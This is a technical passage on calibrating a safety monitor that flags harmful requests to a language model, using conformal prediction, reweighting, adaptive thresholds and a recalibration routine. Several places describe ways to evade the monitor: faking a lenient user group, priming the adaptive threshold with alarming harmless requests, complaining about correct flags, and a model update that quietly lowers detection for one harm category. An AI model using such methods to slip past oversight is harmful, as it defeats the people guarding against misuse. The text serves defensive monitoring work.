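With $\eta=0.5\%$ and $d(t)=80\%$, a threshold with a true false-flag rate of 1% has 1.4% of the calibration set above it, so a company that put only 1% of the set above the threshold would set it too high. But using 1.4% instead has no finite-sample guarantee when $\eta$ and $d(t)$ are estimates, and overestimating either produces too many false flags. It is safer to have a second reviewer check the 50 or so highest-scoring calibration cases, which determine the threshold.

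Noise in the calibration data also affects methods that limit the share of flags that are false. In *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses*, Yu, Wei and Jing (2026) added errors to the calibration data for conformal selection. Depending on the kind of error, the method either exceeded its limit or found far fewer of the target cases. They propose a correction that estimates the number of false selections separately for each predicted class, but they prove only that it meets the limit as the amount of data grows.

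### Weighting the calibration cases

When the mix of harmless cases changes, the company can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble current traffic. If $w(x)$ is the frequency of harmless case $x$ in use divided by its frequency in the calibration data, the weighted p-value is

$$p(x)=\frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1\{S_i\ge s(x)\}+w(x)}{\sum_i w(x_i)+w(x)},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. With exact weights and independent cases, flagging when $p\le\alpha$ keeps the average false-flag rate at or below $\alpha$. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

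The company has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell old harmless requests from new ones, and errors in the weights weaken the guarantee. The company also needs enough calibration cases of any kind of request that has become more common. Suppose security researchers sent 10 of 1,000 harmless calibration requests but now send 30% of harmless traffic. Each of their requests has a weight of 30, so a new one has a p-value of at least $30/1{,}030$, or 2.9%. At a 1% target, the monitor could never flag a request from a researcher, however harmful it was.

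Reweighting the calibration data cannot help with requests unlike anything in it. *SConU* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) uses conformal p-values to test whether a question to a language model departs from the calibration data. A monitor could use a similar test to decide when to abstain.

Another version fixes the weights in advance, usually by age. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the threshold as

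$$\hat q=\inf\Big\{q:\sum_i\tilde w_i\,\mathbf 1\{S_i\le q\}\ge1-\alpha\Big\},\qquad \tilde w_i=\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j},$$

with weights between 0 and 1. For a monitor calibrated on harmless cases, the guarantee from *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) becomes

$$\Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{harmless})\le\alpha+\sum_i\tilde w_i\,d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Z,Z^{i}),$$

where $Z$ is the sequence of calibration cases followed by the new case, and $Z^i$ is the same sequence after case $i$ and the new case trade places. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the limit is $\alpha$ again. Otherwise, the bound is smaller if the cases that differ most from current traffic have little weight. For this reason, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* suggests giving recent cases more weight.

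The company can use this method without knowing the distances, but then it can't tell how far above $\alpha$ the bound is. It also can't discount old cases quickly, because a 1% target needs a total weight of at least 99. If the weights shrink by a constant factor with age, each case must count at least 99% as much as the next newer one.

### A separate threshold for each group

If only the mix of known groups changes, the company can run the split conformal procedure separately in each group, with the same formula for the threshold. The average false-flag rate is then at most $\alpha$ in every group, and so overall, whatever share of traffic each group sends. But the company needs the minimum number of harmless cases in each group. At a 1% limit with 95% confidence for each group, twenty groups require at least 5,980 cases in total.

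Setting a separate threshold for each group doesn't protect against new groups or changes within a group. The company also has to define groups by something users can't easily fake. If anyone can claim to be a security researcher, attackers will choose the group with the loosest threshold.

### Adjusting the threshold after each case

Adaptive conformal inference changes the threshold as feedback arrives. The monitor flags harmless case $t$ if its p-value is at most $\alpha_t$, and then updates

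$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the monitor flagged the case and 0 if it didn't. A false flag makes the monitor stricter about flagging, and each harmless case it leaves alone makes it slightly less strict. The step size $\gamma$ sets the speed.

Adding up the updates over $T$ harmless cases gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t=\alpha T+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

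Because the monitor flags nothing when $\alpha_t$ is zero or less, $\alpha_{T+1}$ can't fall below $-\gamma$. The number of false flags is therefore at most $\alpha T+(\alpha_1+\gamma)/\gamma$. With $\alpha=\alpha_1=1\%$ and $\gamma=0.005$, the monitor can raise at most 103 false flags in 10,000 harmless cases, however the traffic changes.

This method suits a company that reviews every flag, because the company then sees every false flag. It can treat unflagged cases as harmless, which makes little difference when harm is rare. But reviews must be quick, because the bound assumes that feedback on each case arrives before the next one.

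The guarantee covers only the long-run average and doesn't ensure that the monitor catches harmful cases. With these settings, two false flags in a row reduce $\alpha_t$ from 1% to 0.01%. With 999 calibration cases, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1%, so the monitor can't flag anything until 18 more harmless cases have passed. An attacker could trigger this with alarming but harmless requests and then send a harmful one. A step size of 0.0005 makes the attack slower but allows up to 121 false flags in 10,000 cases.

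### Online abstention with partial feedback

A company may learn whether a verdict was right only when the monitor issues one. Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, designed a method for language models that answer questions or say "I don't know". In each round, the system draws a confidence threshold at random from a grid, answers if its confidence is high enough, and receives a thumbs up or down. It then makes thresholds that did badly less likely. For each threshold $\tau$, the loss in round $t$ is

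$$\ell_t(\tau)=\frac{a_t(\tau)+\lambda\,d_t(\tau)}{1+\lambda},$$

where $a_t$ is 1 if the system abstains and 0 otherwise. For an answer, $d_t$ is its error (1 if wrong, 0 if right), and for an abstention it is the target error rate $\alpha$. The setting $\lambda$ determines how much errors matter compared with abstentions.

Feedback on one answer also applies to every other threshold that would have given the same answer. Lee and colleagues' method uses this to learn almost as fast as if it received the correct answer each time. Over $T$ rounds with $H$ possible thresholds, the number of errors beyond the allowed share of answers grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T\ln H}$. This bound holds even if the questions change arbitrarily or depend on the system's earlier answers.

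For a monitor, this method limits selective risk, not the false-flag rate. Its guarantee is also loose for strict targets. With $H = 100$ thresholds and $T = 10{,}000$ rounds, $\sqrt{\ln H/T}$ is about 2 percentage points, before including constants and dividing by coverage. The method also assumes the feedback is correct, but a user who wanted help with an attack has an incentive to complain about a correct flag.

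### When only reviewed cases have labels

Reviewers usually see only the requests that the monitor flagged or abstained on, so most labels come from the top of the score range. In the opening table, they would see 588 of the 9,800 harmless requests. If the company recalibrated on only those 588 with a 1% target, the new threshold would flag about 0.06% of all harmless requests, and the monitor would catch far fewer harmful ones.

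Calibrating only on cleared requests has the opposite effect, just as calibrating on runs that finished without a flag did. With the figures in the opening table, it would raise the false-flag rate to about 7%. Bista and colleagues warn that emails confirmed as legitimate by automatic clearance, by analysts and by customers each have their own selection bias.

The cleanest solution is to draw a random sample of requests before the monitor acts on them and have reviewers label all of it. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 980 harmless requests, which are exchangeable with the rest of that period's harmless traffic. The company can also use its existing reviews if it knows the probability $r_i$ that request $i$ went to review. It estimates the false-flag rate at threshold $t$ as

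$$\frac{\sum_i \mathbf 1\{S_i>t\}/r_i}{\sum_i 1/r_i},$$

with both sums over the reviewed harmless requests. If reviewers label every flag and abstention and a random 5% of cleared requests, each cleared request counts twenty times. This corrects the selection bias but doesn't by itself provide a finite-sample guarantee. It also fails for requests that had no chance of review.

### A recalibration routine

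1. **Freeze the whole monitor.** This includes the model version, system prompt, probe, layer, pooling rule, unit of analysis and target rate. The company should also decide in advance what would make it stop trusting the threshold.
2. **Calibrate on a fresh random sample.** Reviewers label it without seeing the scores, and a second reviewer checks the highest-scoring cases. If the sample is too small for the target, the monitor shouldn't flag anything automatically.
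3. **Store two test sets.** One contains the harmless calibration cases, and the other contains labelled harmful cases of each important kind. Few people should be able to change either set. In one of Shire and Kim's tests, an attacker who controlled a model update lowered detection for a single category of harm. Neither the AUROC check nor a check on harmless scores noticed, but labelled harmful prompts from that category did.
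4. **Recalibrate before every update goes live.** The company scores both sets with the new model, sets a new threshold from the harmless cases and measures detection for each kind of harm. The old model and threshold stay in use until this is done. If the harmless cases no longer resemble current traffic, the company needs a new sample first.
5. **Measure both error rates in use.** If reviewers check every flag, the company can divide the number of false flags by the estimated number of harmless requests, both overall and for each large group of users. For missed harm, it has to review a random sample of cleared requests. With 999 calibration cases and a 1% target, the true false-flag rate can easily be 1.5% without any shift, so 2% is a more sensible alarm level than 1.1%.
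6. **Fall back to review when a check fails.** If the false-flag rate is too high, requests above the flag threshold go to a reviewer or a stronger model instead of being blocked. If detection has fallen, cleared requests need a second check too, because the score itself may be at fault. When there are too many for the reviewers, the company should return to the previous model version or suspend the affected feature until it has recalibrated the monitor.
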